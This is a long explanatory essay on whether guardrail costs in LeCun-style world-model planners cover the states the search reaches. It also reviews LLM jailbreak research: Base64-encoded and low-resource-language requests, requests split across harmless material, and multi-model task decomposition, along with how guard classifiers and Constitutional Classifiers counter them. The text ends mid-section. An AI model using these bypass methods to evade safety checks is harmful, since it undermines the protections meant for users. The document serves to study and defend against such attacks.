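# Whether guardrail costs cover the states a planner's world model can reach

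## How a planning agent with a guardrail cost chooses actions

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by searching over candidate plans. It predicts where each plan would lead using a world model, which has learned to predict the next state of the world from the current state and an action. A cost function assigns each predicted outcome a number, and the agent carries out the plan with the lowest cost. Some designs split this cost into a task cost, which measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal, and a guardrail cost, which penalises predicted outcomes that are dangerous. Engineers can write the guardrail cost by hand, for instance as a rule about distances or temperatures, or train it on examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

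The scheme comes from control engineering, where forward models of this kind have been standard since the 1950s under the name model-predictive control. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes it as the basis for general-purpose AI, but has the system learn the world model and part of the cost from data. LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, is a leading advocate of the approach.

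### One decision, step by step

Suppose a household robot has to carry a tea towel from the sink to a hook on the far side of a gas stove with one burner lit. An encoder network compresses a camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the observation. The world model predicts these numbers rather than pixels, because a video contains far more detail than any model could predict. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure while ignoring the position of every molecule.

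Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a compressed latent state can hold enough information for the task but still lack a fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. If the encoder drops whether a burner is lit, no later component can recover that information from that latent state.

The planner is the search procedure that proposes action sequences, such as lifting the towel and then moving it 20 cm to the left. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the state after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. These predictions are imagined states, meaning latent states that are not encoded from camera images. Since each prediction is the input to the next, a small early error can grow, particularly once the imagined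 trajectory moves beyond the model's training data.

Then the agent scores the plan. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, attaches the task cost to the final imagined state and the guardrail cost to every imagined state on the way there. For a plan of T actions that produces imagined states s₁ to s_T, the total is

total cost = task(s_T) + guardrail(s₁) + guardrail(s₂) + … + guardrail(s_T)

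Summing the guardrail cost over the whole trajectory matters because a check on the final state alone might pass a plan in which a towel brushes a flame before ending up on its hook.

The planner keeps proposing and scoring plans until it stops finding any with a much lower cost. The robot then executes only the first action, or the first few, of the lowest-cost plan, takes a new picture and starts again. Replanning corrects a good deal of drift because every round begins from a real observation, but it does not prevent a harmful first action. It also misses harm that occurs after the last step of the plan, so some designs add a critic, a trained network that estimates the cost a state will lead to later.

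### The cross-entropy method

LeCun leaves the choice of search method open. If the world model and the cost are smooth, the planner can use gradients to calculate which small change to each action would lower the total cost. If the cost has sudden jumps, tree search or a gradient-free method may work better. The cross-entropy method, a widely used gradient-free method, only requires that the planner can run the world model and compute the cost.

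The planner works in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of random plans from a probability distribution, usually a bell curve for each number in the plan. It uses the world model to predict each plan's outcome and keeps the few plans with the lowest total cost. It then adjusts the distribution to match the mean and spread of those plans, and draws the next batch from it. After several rounds, the distribution has narrowed around a low-cost plan.

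To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the robot's plan is a single number, the distance in centimetres that the towel's path bends away from the burner. Each centimetre of detour adds 0.1 to the task cost because the towel ends up a centimetre further from its hook. The guardrail cost is zero for detours of 30 cm or more and rises by 0.5 for each centimetre short of that. The planner starts by drawing six plans from a bell curve centred on 20 cm, with a standard deviation of 20 cm.

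| Detour (cm) | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 35 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 44 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |

The three detours with the lowest totals are 26, 35 and 44 cm, so the next bell curve has a mean of 35 cm and a standard deviation of about 7 cm. Six draws from it might be 24, 29, 33, 36, 40 and 45 cm. Of these, 29, 33 and 36 cm have the lowest totals, so the following curve has a mean of about 33 cm and a standard deviation of about 3 cm. Further rounds converge on 30 cm, where the total is lowest, at 3. A real planner does the same with far more samples, and with several numbers for every time step.

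Only the guardrail column keeps the towel away from the flame here. If that column is set to zero, the three lowest-cost options of the original six become 2, 9 and 18 cm. The next curve centres on about 10 cm, and later rounds head for a straight line over the burner because that is the shortest way to the hook. Wang and colleagues observe that when an agent plans with a model, the planner's search distribution determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. Similarly, the guardrail cost has to be accurate for the states that the search visits, and these shift from round to round towards whatever currently scores as low-cost.

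### LeCun's proposal and its claim to safety

The cost in LeCun's 2022 design has an intrinsic part and a critic. The intrinsic cost is immutable. LeCun rules out training it because a modifiable cost could drift towards bad behaviour. The intrinsic cost takes a current or imagined state and returns a number for the agent's immediate "discomfort". The number would be high near extreme heat or fire, or when the agent wields a dangerous tool. A robot would have further terms for excessive external force and dangerous electrical or chemical surroundings. Social terms could also be included, such as one that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

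The critic, by contrast, learns from states the agent stores during planning, both real and imagined, along with the intrinsic cost of each. Training adjusts the critic so that its output for a stored state is close to the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. The simplest version minimises the squared difference between the two. This lets the agent anticipate trouble beyond the end of its plan. However, the critic also inherits the gaps in the intrinsic cost, so if a hazard has an intrinsic cost of zero, the critic learns to predict zero cost for it.

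How much does immutability secure? In the 2022 paper the total is a weighted sum,

C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + u_k·IC_k(s) + v₁·TC₁(s) + … + v_l·TC_l(s)

where the IC terms are intrinsic costs and the TC terms belong to the critic. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task at hand. So the terms are fixed and their weights are not, and a configurator that pushed the weight of the heat term close to zero would leave the term intact and useless. The inputs may move as well. The intrinsic cost operates on latent states, and if the encoder goes on learning, an unchanged function receives numbers whose meaning has changed.

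By the Harvard lecture, LeCun was calling the protective terms guardrail objectives and described them as immutable and ensuring safety. The slides place them at every level of a hierarchy of plans, from "get to the airport" down to individual movements. The slides also allow for a world that is only partly predictable. The world model can produce several possible outcomes for one plan, and the planner can optimise for the worst outcome or the average.

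The agent applies these terms at inference, when it chooses an action, and LeCun bases the claim that such systems would be safer than language models on this. Developers make a language model safer mostly by fine-tuning, further training that makes harmful answers less likely. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design not by fine-tuning". In an interview on 8 July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said of future systems and their guardrails that "by construction, they will have to abide by those guardrails", and called the architecture "safe by construction". But LeCun also said that designing or training the objectives and guardrails so that the system does nothing intrinsically dangerous is "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible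 one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised the proposal for leaving that problem open.

Read literally, the claim is that a planner of this kind cannot skip the guardrail cost, since every plan passes through it before the robot moves. That is an advantage over a system whose safety consists only of trained habits, but it doesn't ensure that the score is correct. LeCun's argument against fine-tuning, in the conversation with Manyika, is that experts can train a language model on the common questions but never on the long tail of uncommon ones, where a model that seemed smart suddenly gives nonsense. The same argument applies to a guardrail cost trained on labelled examples of danger. A hand-written one needs no labels, but somebody has to foresee what it should contain and express it in terms of a learned latent state.

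The description of how strictly guardrails bind the agent has also changed. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a guardrail penalty. In the 2025 interview, LeCun instead described a system that can only accomplish its objective "subject to the guardrails", which implies a hard constraint, a limit that no gain on the task can outweigh. A hard constraint protects better when the guardrail cost scores states correctly, but neither method protects against a dangerous state that the cost rates as harmless.

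The claim does not cover the reactive policy in the 2022 design, a network that maps a state directly to an action. Because planning is slow, LeCun has the agent train this policy to imitate the planner's choices. When the agent acts through the policy, it uses neither the world model nor the cost. Any caution in its actions then comes from imitation, which is much closer to fine-tuning than to enforcement.

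LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, as Observer reported. AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems on its website, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, and says in a statement reposted by Conffab that agents plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The company has not yet released a product. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

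### Four combinations of prediction and cost

For any one plan, the prediction and the guardrail score can each be right or wrong. Suppose the robot is in a new kitchen, where the stove has an electric hotplate that will scorch a towel without any flame. Suppose also that its guardrail cost was trained on data in which every example of a dangerous stove showed a flame. The lowest-cost plan for the task drags the towel across the hotplate.

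| Prediction | Guardrail score | What happens | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | The world model predicts a scorched towel, the guardrail cost is high, and the planner settles on a detour | The guardrail works |
| Right | Wrong | The world model predicts a scorched towel, but the guardrail cost is low because there is no flame, and the robot carries out the plan | Coverage gap |
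| Wrong | Right | The world model predicts that the towel will clear the hotplate, the guardrail cost is correctly low for that harmless imagined state, and the real towel scorches | Prediction error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The world model predicts that the towel will clear the hotplate, and the guardrail cost would have been low for a scorched towel anyway | Both at once; repairing either one alone leaves the plan in place |

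A component's coverage is the set of states on which its training or testing was good enough for people to rely on it. The coverage gap is the set of states that the world model predicts correctly but the guardrail cost scores wrongly. These errors are dangerous when the score is too low, because a planner that minimises cost will tend to choose actions that lead to those states. A score that is too high is harmless but can make the planner inefficient. For example, a robot whose guardrail cost is high for every kitchen appliance will take needless detours.

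The world model and the guardrail cost probably cover different states because they learn from different data. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Its planning version then needed less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to pick and place objects in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no data, according to the abstract that Language Log quotes. Nobody had to label any of that footage as safe or dangerous, but a learned guardrail cost needs such labels, and labelled examples of harm are scarce. A scorched towel may therefore resemble the world model's training data but be out-of-distribution for the guardrail cost, meaning unlike the data it was trained on. Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, call the general pattern mismatched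 generalization, in which abilities extend to inputs or states that the safety mechanism does not reach.

The coverage gap and prediction error need different remedies. A world model can estimate its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than randomness in the world. The planner can then penalize uncertain plans, which helps against prediction error if the estimate is accurate. But the world model may be confident and entirely correct where there is a coverage gap, so its uncertainty estimate can't be relied on to detect the gap. Detection would have to come from the guardrail cost or a separate check on it.

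### Missing hazards and underestimated ones

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a dangerous state can get a low score. In a specification error, the cost omits the hazard. For example, if the towel is wet, it may drip on the tiles and somebody may slip. The world model might predict the puddle correctly, but nobody thought to penalise puddles. In cost underestimation, the cost includes the hazard, but the predicted state or the predicted cost makes it look smaller than it is. The hotplate is an example of underestimation, because burning was on the list of dangers but the guardrail cost failed to register it in an unfamiliar form.

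Underestimation covers both the second and third rows of the table, because either a bad forecast or a bad score can make a hazard look small. The survey does not always separate the two, because its formal definition allows a world model to output the safety cost along with the next state. If one network does both, a wrong cost forecast counts as a failure of the world model. The two failures are easier to separate when the guardrail cost is its own component. The puddle and the hotplate then both fall in the coverage gap, because the prediction is correct and the score is wrong, but they need different fixes. More pictures of burns might fix the hotplate case, but they would not add puddles to the list.

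A guardrail cost can also be accurate for each state and still fail because of how the costs are combined. Wang and colleagues note that a limit on expected cost restricts the average over many runs, not each run, so a planner can satisfy it while permitting a few severe violations.

The survey assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something safety-relevant went wrong, and treats the later stages as places the error passed through. To identify that stage, an investigator needs the predicted states, the scores of the plans that the planner compared and the action the robot executed, as well as the outcome, such as a scorched towel. Wang and colleagues find that studies of real systems often report a behaviour or an anomaly without the intermediate records, which makes these failures hard to tell apart afterwards. They also stress that satisfying an internal cost limit does not show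 that the system predicted the real cost correctly, or that the cost expressed every relevant harm.

Specification error is an old problem, and it would remain even if every component worked as built. Less is settled about hazards that designers did include in the guardrail cost. Can a planner's search reach states that its world model predicts correctly but its guardrail cost wrongly scores as safe? As world models learn from ever more unlabelled data, what would keep the guardrail cost's coverage matched to theirs?

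## What language-model jailbreaks show about safety training that lags behind capability

Language models provide the best-documented case of a safety mechanism falling behind a system's abilities. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and it picks up languages, file formats and codes along the way. They then fine-tune it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks still got past the refusals.

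One way safety training fails is through competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An attacker can, for example, ask for an answer that opens with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, but refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model tends to answer. When researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%.

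The other failure mode is mismatched generalization, which arises in language models because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. In a planner, competing objectives would correspond to a task gain that outweighs a guardrail penalty, and mismatched generalization would correspond to states that the world model can reach but the guardrail costs don't cover.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They first used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety evaluations. They then used 317 requests that GPT-4 had written and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They did not look at this second set until they had collected the results. They labelled the answers by hand.

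For each of the 32 requests, at least one method got GPT-4 to answer, and the same was true of Claude. On the larger set, where only the three strongest methods were tried, at least one of them worked on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The strongest methods combined tricks of both kinds, so these totals don't show how much each explanation contributes. They also include answers that were on topic but inaccurate.

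### Why a model could follow an encoded request without refusing it

The clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and symbols. Large models learn to read it during pretraining. Safety training probably contains no harmful requests in this form, so a model hasn't been trained to refuse them. It decodes the string and follows the instruction as it would any other.

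The results for the 32 requests were as follows. In the encoded condition, the researchers asked for the answer in Base64 too.

| Model | Request | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Encoded | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Encoded | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
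| Claude v1.3 | Encoded | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe on these inputs only because it couldn't read the code. GPT-4 was less safe because it was capable enough to read it.

GPT-4 still refused two thirds of the encoded requests, though, so the mismatch was only partial. When the researchers encoded the request but asked for a plain answer, GPT-4 answered only 9% and Claude none. An unfamiliar request was therefore rarely enough by itself to get past the safety training, and the form of the answer also mattered. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the companies' safety data, so their explanation that it lacked encoded requests is an inference.

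In "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?", Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. For instance, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. GPT-4 could not reliably follow a simple letter-substitution cipher, but a successor might, and each such new ability would need safety training to match.

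### Low-resource languages in 2025 and 2026

Translation allows a broader test. Models often handle low-resource languages, which have little text online, better than the amount of text would suggest. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2, a large web corpus that excludes English. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averages 67.0 across seven kinds of task in 14 African languages, compared with 81.0 in English. Safety research has dealt mostly with English.

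In 2023, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, but less than 15% of the time with high-resource ones. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, and conclude that the gap between languages persists.

Commercial developers have closed much of the safety gap between English and low-resource languages for simple requests. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models from five companies. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with a maximum of 17.4% in isiZulu. Deng and colleagues had measured a rate of 83% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023. Longer conversations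 that led up to the harmful request gradually still worked, but they also worked in English, at rates between 53% and 84%, so that weakness is not specific to low-resource languages.

Small open models still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The differences were even larger in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), where four open models refused 83% to 100% of harmful prompts in English and 5% to 60% in Somali. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, refused all 100 prompts in English and 7 in Somali. In *LSR* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, refused about 90%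 in English and 35% to 55% in four West African languages, but these figures are rough because the test used only 14 prompts per language.

One commercial model may look so weak, even though Marx and Dunaiski found most of them sound, partly because a model that does not refuse can give a useless answer rather than a harmful one. The results also depend on the setting. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. Each model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages.

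Four commercial models used the tool for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95%, which suggests that the models had not simply become readier to use it. Once these models had fetched a page, 46.5% of their answers to English requests were harmful, compared with 67.2% for Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% for four low-resource languages. Developers may have taught models to refuse translated requests in ordinary chat but done less for translated requests that involve a tool, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

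There is little public evidence on how safely the newest models respond in low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests. The rate rises to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where the model also receives standing safety instructions. The tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language.

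Recent evidence on unusual formats is more limited. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested whether combining known prompting techniques would jailbreak gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They used ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. The success rate was 14.3% for a single technique and 71.4% for a combination. Those rates equal one and five categories out of seven, so the measurement is coarse, and it covers only one small model.

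### Failing to detect harm and failing to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered it without refusing. Aziz and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a request, to tell these apart. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction v. For a new request x with activations h(x), the harmfulness score is

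s(x) = h(x) · v

which measures how far the request lies in the harmful direction. Removing this direction from the activations almost stopped one model from refusing harmful requests and cut refusals below 15% in the other two, so refusals do depend on it.

In low-resource languages, the scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. But harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, and many scored too low for the model to refuse. One or two examples per class in the target language often improved the threshold of a classifier built on these scores. The researchers then used a more elaborate classifier to decide when to strengthen or remove the direction as the model answered. With 32 examples per class, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests reached 54.5 percentage points in low-resource languages, up from about 34 in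 the unmodified models.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the direction that represents harmfulness in English reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It was below 10% for every pairing of model and language except Swahili in a Llama model, where it was about 27%. Native speakers also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture, but the models represented these versions much like literal translations, so unfamiliar phrasing doesn't explain most of the loss.

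The two findings are partly compatible, because a weak signal can still rank requests correctly. They conflict on Amharic in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues found a usable ranking but Oppong and colleagues found a slightly reversed signal, which could not produce one. The teams used different prompts and layers, and one derived its direction from ten languages while the other used English alone. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Resolving it matters for repair, because recalibration is enough to fix a signal that is present but too low, whereas a missing signal requires new training.

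### Guard classifiers across languages and formats

Developers can also move the safety judgement to a separate model, called a guard classifier, which reads a request, an answer or both and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. This is the closest common equivalent of a guardrail cost in language systems, although cost critics that steer text during generation are closer still. The main model can't override the classifier's decision, which removes much of the problem of competing objectives.

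Separation does not remove mismatched generalization, because most guards also learn from examples. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, a guard for Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, which centres on English. They also describe CultureGuard, which was trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, checked by native speakers. It outperformed guards trained on translated English examples and worked in languages outside its training set.

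Translation gives mixed results. Naively translated training data made LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, perform worse. A phrase can lose its harmful intent in translation, and some harms are local. But for detecting toxic content in low-resource languages, Bell and colleagues found that translating the input into English and then classifying it usually worked better than using a multilingual classifier. This puts the input in a language the classifier already covers, though translation errors can mislead it.

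Another approach trains a guard to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. MrGuard, which does this, improved F1 by more than 15% on average across eight languages. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed harms and false alarms. MrGuard also stayed robust when attackers mixed languages within a prompt.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to widen a guard's coverage. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They used a model without safety training to generate requests and answers that fit the list. To train the classifiers on the same content in many forms, they translated and reworded these examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and combined these changes. They also had a model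 generate new attacks.

One classifier reads the request. Another reads the answer as the main model produces it and estimates at each point whether the complete answer will be harmful, much as a critic does for a plan.

Volunteers tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it impractical.

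On a sample of the participants' attack prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time. Ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%, and adding both classifiers brought it down to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers.

The team then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training augmentations. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They generally improved with more kinds of transformation in the training data, more data, and larger models.

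This is good evidence that training on varied examples can extend a learned safety check to forms of input that were not in its training data. Rewording the examples does not fix specification errors, because it does not add the harms that the constitution leaves out.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two gaps in the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into pieces scattered through harmless material, or get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the request. Such attacks also impair the model. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Much of the ability survived, and the authors expected attackers to find methods that preserve more.

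The team therefore had one classifier judge the answer together with the request. Testers then found about 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, down from about 0.019, but the system needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, the team added a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the main model's activations with almost no extra computation. Only the exchanges it flags, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a full classifier.

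The final system used about 40 times less computation than the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of ordinary queries. In more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions. The probe and the full classifier worked better together than either did alone, partly because their errors differed.

A probe partly achieves safety-capability parity because it reads what the main model has already computed. If that model has decoded a disguised request, the probe may be able to use the decoded content. But the probe still learns from examples. Aziz and colleagues found lower harmfulness scores in low-resource languages, which suggests that a threshold set on familiar inputs could be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

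Harm spread over several requests is also hard for guards to catch. Anthropic had outside testers at Trajectory Labs spend roughly 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5.1, and they did not succeed with that model alone. In ten sessions they split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, and in four of these they got a working attack with help from a less capable model. Better scoring of single requests would not have stopped them, because the policy allowed each request.

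Wide safety margins also affect ordinary users. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless work. Fewer than 5% of sessions with its predecessor, Fable 5, involved a fallback to a weaker model, according to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

### The conditions behind the failure

Mismatched generalization arises in language models when the model has an ability, the model or guard learns its safety response from examples, and those examples include none of the relevant kind. Changing any one of these conditions changes the outcome.

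A model that fails to understand harmful requests can look safer than it is. Nawal and colleagues tested open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that harmful answers became less common outside English, mainly on requests the models failed to understand. When the models had to reply in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of their harmless answers were real refusals, while 51.5% were excuses about the language or unusable text. A more capable model with the same safety training would lose that accidental protection.

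Training on examples helps with inputs that resemble them. Wei and colleagues report that role-play attacks failed on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. The model even refused a harmless role-play request. But this training did not stop other attack methods from working.

A planner's guardrail cost learns its response from examples only if it is trained rather than written by hand. The planner may also have abilities that the safety examples don't cover, depending on where its search leads. The search itself, rather than a human attacker, might then find the states the examples missed.

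## The theoretical case that search reaches states the guardrail cost cannot score

A planner's search can expose a gap in the guardrail cost's coverage only if the world model predicts states that the cost has not learned to score. This is likely because of how the two components learn.

### Unlabelled video and labelled hazards

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of internet video, mostly from YouTube. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) masked patches of each video and had a second network predict the encoder's output for the missing parts, so the training targets came from the video itself. A person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to watch it all once, even without stopping to label hazards.

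They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor of what a robot arm's actions lead to, using 62 hours of unlabelled video of people operating an arm by remote control. "Unlabelled" here means that the predictor received the video and the arm's recorded positions, but no rewards, task description or record of whether the attempt succeeded. The video included failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a world model can learn as much from a dropped cup as from one that lands on the table. A learned guardrail cost can't be trained on the dropped-cup clip until someone has labelled the drop safe or dangerous.

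The million hours of video somewhat overstate the asymmetry, because they trained the encoder to represent scenes, while only the 62 hours of robot recordings trained the predictor on the effects of the arm's actions. If the video included burning cloth but the recordings never showed the arm holding cloth over a flame, the encoder may represent burning cloth well while the predictor fails to predict the fire, which would be a prediction error rather than a coverage gap. But robot recordings don't need hazard labels either, so adding more can extend the world model's coverage without extending the guardrail cost's. V-JEPA 2's own planner has no guardrail cost. It minimises the distance between the predicted state and the encoded image of a goal.

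### A bound on the guardrail cost's error

How much can a test on labelled states reveal about the states a planner scores? Let p(s) be the share of labelled states that are state s, and q(s) the share of the planner's scored states that are s. Let e(s) be the size of the guardrail cost's error at s, for instance 1 for a missed hazard and 0 for a correct score. The average error over the planner's states is

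average error under q = Σ q(s)·e(s) = Σ [q(s)/p(s)]·p(s)·e(s)

If C is the largest of the ratios q(s)/p(s), then replacing every ratio with C can only increase the sum, so

average error under q ≤ C × average error under p

Suppose the robot with the tea towel has a guardrail cost that recognises burning in a flame and misses scorching on a hotplate.

| State | Share of labelled states | Share of planner's states | Ratio | Error |
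| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing dangerous | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Towel burns in a flame | 9.9% | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Towel scorches on a hotplate | 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 1 |

The guardrail cost is wrong 0.1% of the time on labelled states and 20% of the time on the planner's states. In this case, the error on the planner's states is the largest the bound allows, 200 × 0.1% = 20%.

If the labelled data contain no hotplates, p is zero where q is not, and no bound exists. Suppose two worlds agree on every labelled state, but hotplates are harmless in one and dangerous in the other. Training produces the same guardrail cost in both worlds, so the cost must be wrong in one of them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the general point that labels outside the range of the training data could be anything, so nobody can estimate the error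 there from that data.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed set of recordings, call a ratio of this kind a concentrability coefficient. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the amount of data sufficient to learn a good policy grows in proportion to this coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data. These theorems cover learning a whole policy, which is harder than learning to score single states, so they are only a guide here.

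*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes covering the states that one policy visits from covering the states that any policy could visit. Covering every policy is very demanding. In Go, for example, some policy leads to almost every position, so the data would have to include nearly all of them. A planner is closer to this second case because its search can propose any sequence of actions.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown best policy. Approximate diagnostics are available. It helps that a planner's designers can log every state the planner scores. But they would still have to compare two distributions over latent states, and in V-JEPA 2's robot version a single latent state has about 360,000 numbers.

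A large C permits a large error without implying one. A gentler bound uses the average of q/p over the planner's states instead of the maximum:

average error under q ≤ √(average ratio × average squared error under p)

Suppose the planner spends 0.1% of its time in a region that contains one in a million labelled states, and elsewhere the two distributions match. The largest ratio is 1,000, but the average ratio is about 2. If the cost is wrong on 1% of labelled states, the first bound allows an error rate of 1,000%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The second allows at most √(2 × 0.01), or about 14%.

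But both bounds describe the average state the planner scores, and the robot carries out only one plan, which the planner picks because its score is low.

### When the planner picks a harmful candidate

Suppose 1 candidate plan in 100 ends in a harmful state that the guardrail cost scores as harmless. If the planner draws N candidates independently, the probability of drawing at least one such plan is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for 10 candidates and 95% for 300.

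Real planners draw many more candidates. The standard planner in Tian, Wen and Li (2026), *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, draws 300 in each of 30 rounds. V-JEPA 2's planner draws 800 in each of 10 rounds to choose a single action. The rate of 1 in 100 is invented, but even at 1 in 10,000, a batch of 800 would include at least one harmful candidate about 8% of the time.

A harmful candidate does damage only if the planner picks it. Suppose the best safe plan takes the towel around the hotplate at a total cost of 3, and a harmful plan drags it across the hotplate at a task cost of 1. If the guardrail cost correctly adds 5, the harmful plan totals 6 and the planner picks the safe one. If the guardrail cost adds nothing, the harmful plan totals 1 and the planner picks it. But if the harmful plan had a task cost of 4, the planner would pick the safe plan even if the guardrail cost added nothing.

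So the result depends on how the total costs of the missed plans compare with those of the safe ones. In the table below, the safe plans' total costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, except in the first and last rows, where only the order of the costs matters. The harmful plans again make up 1% of candidates.

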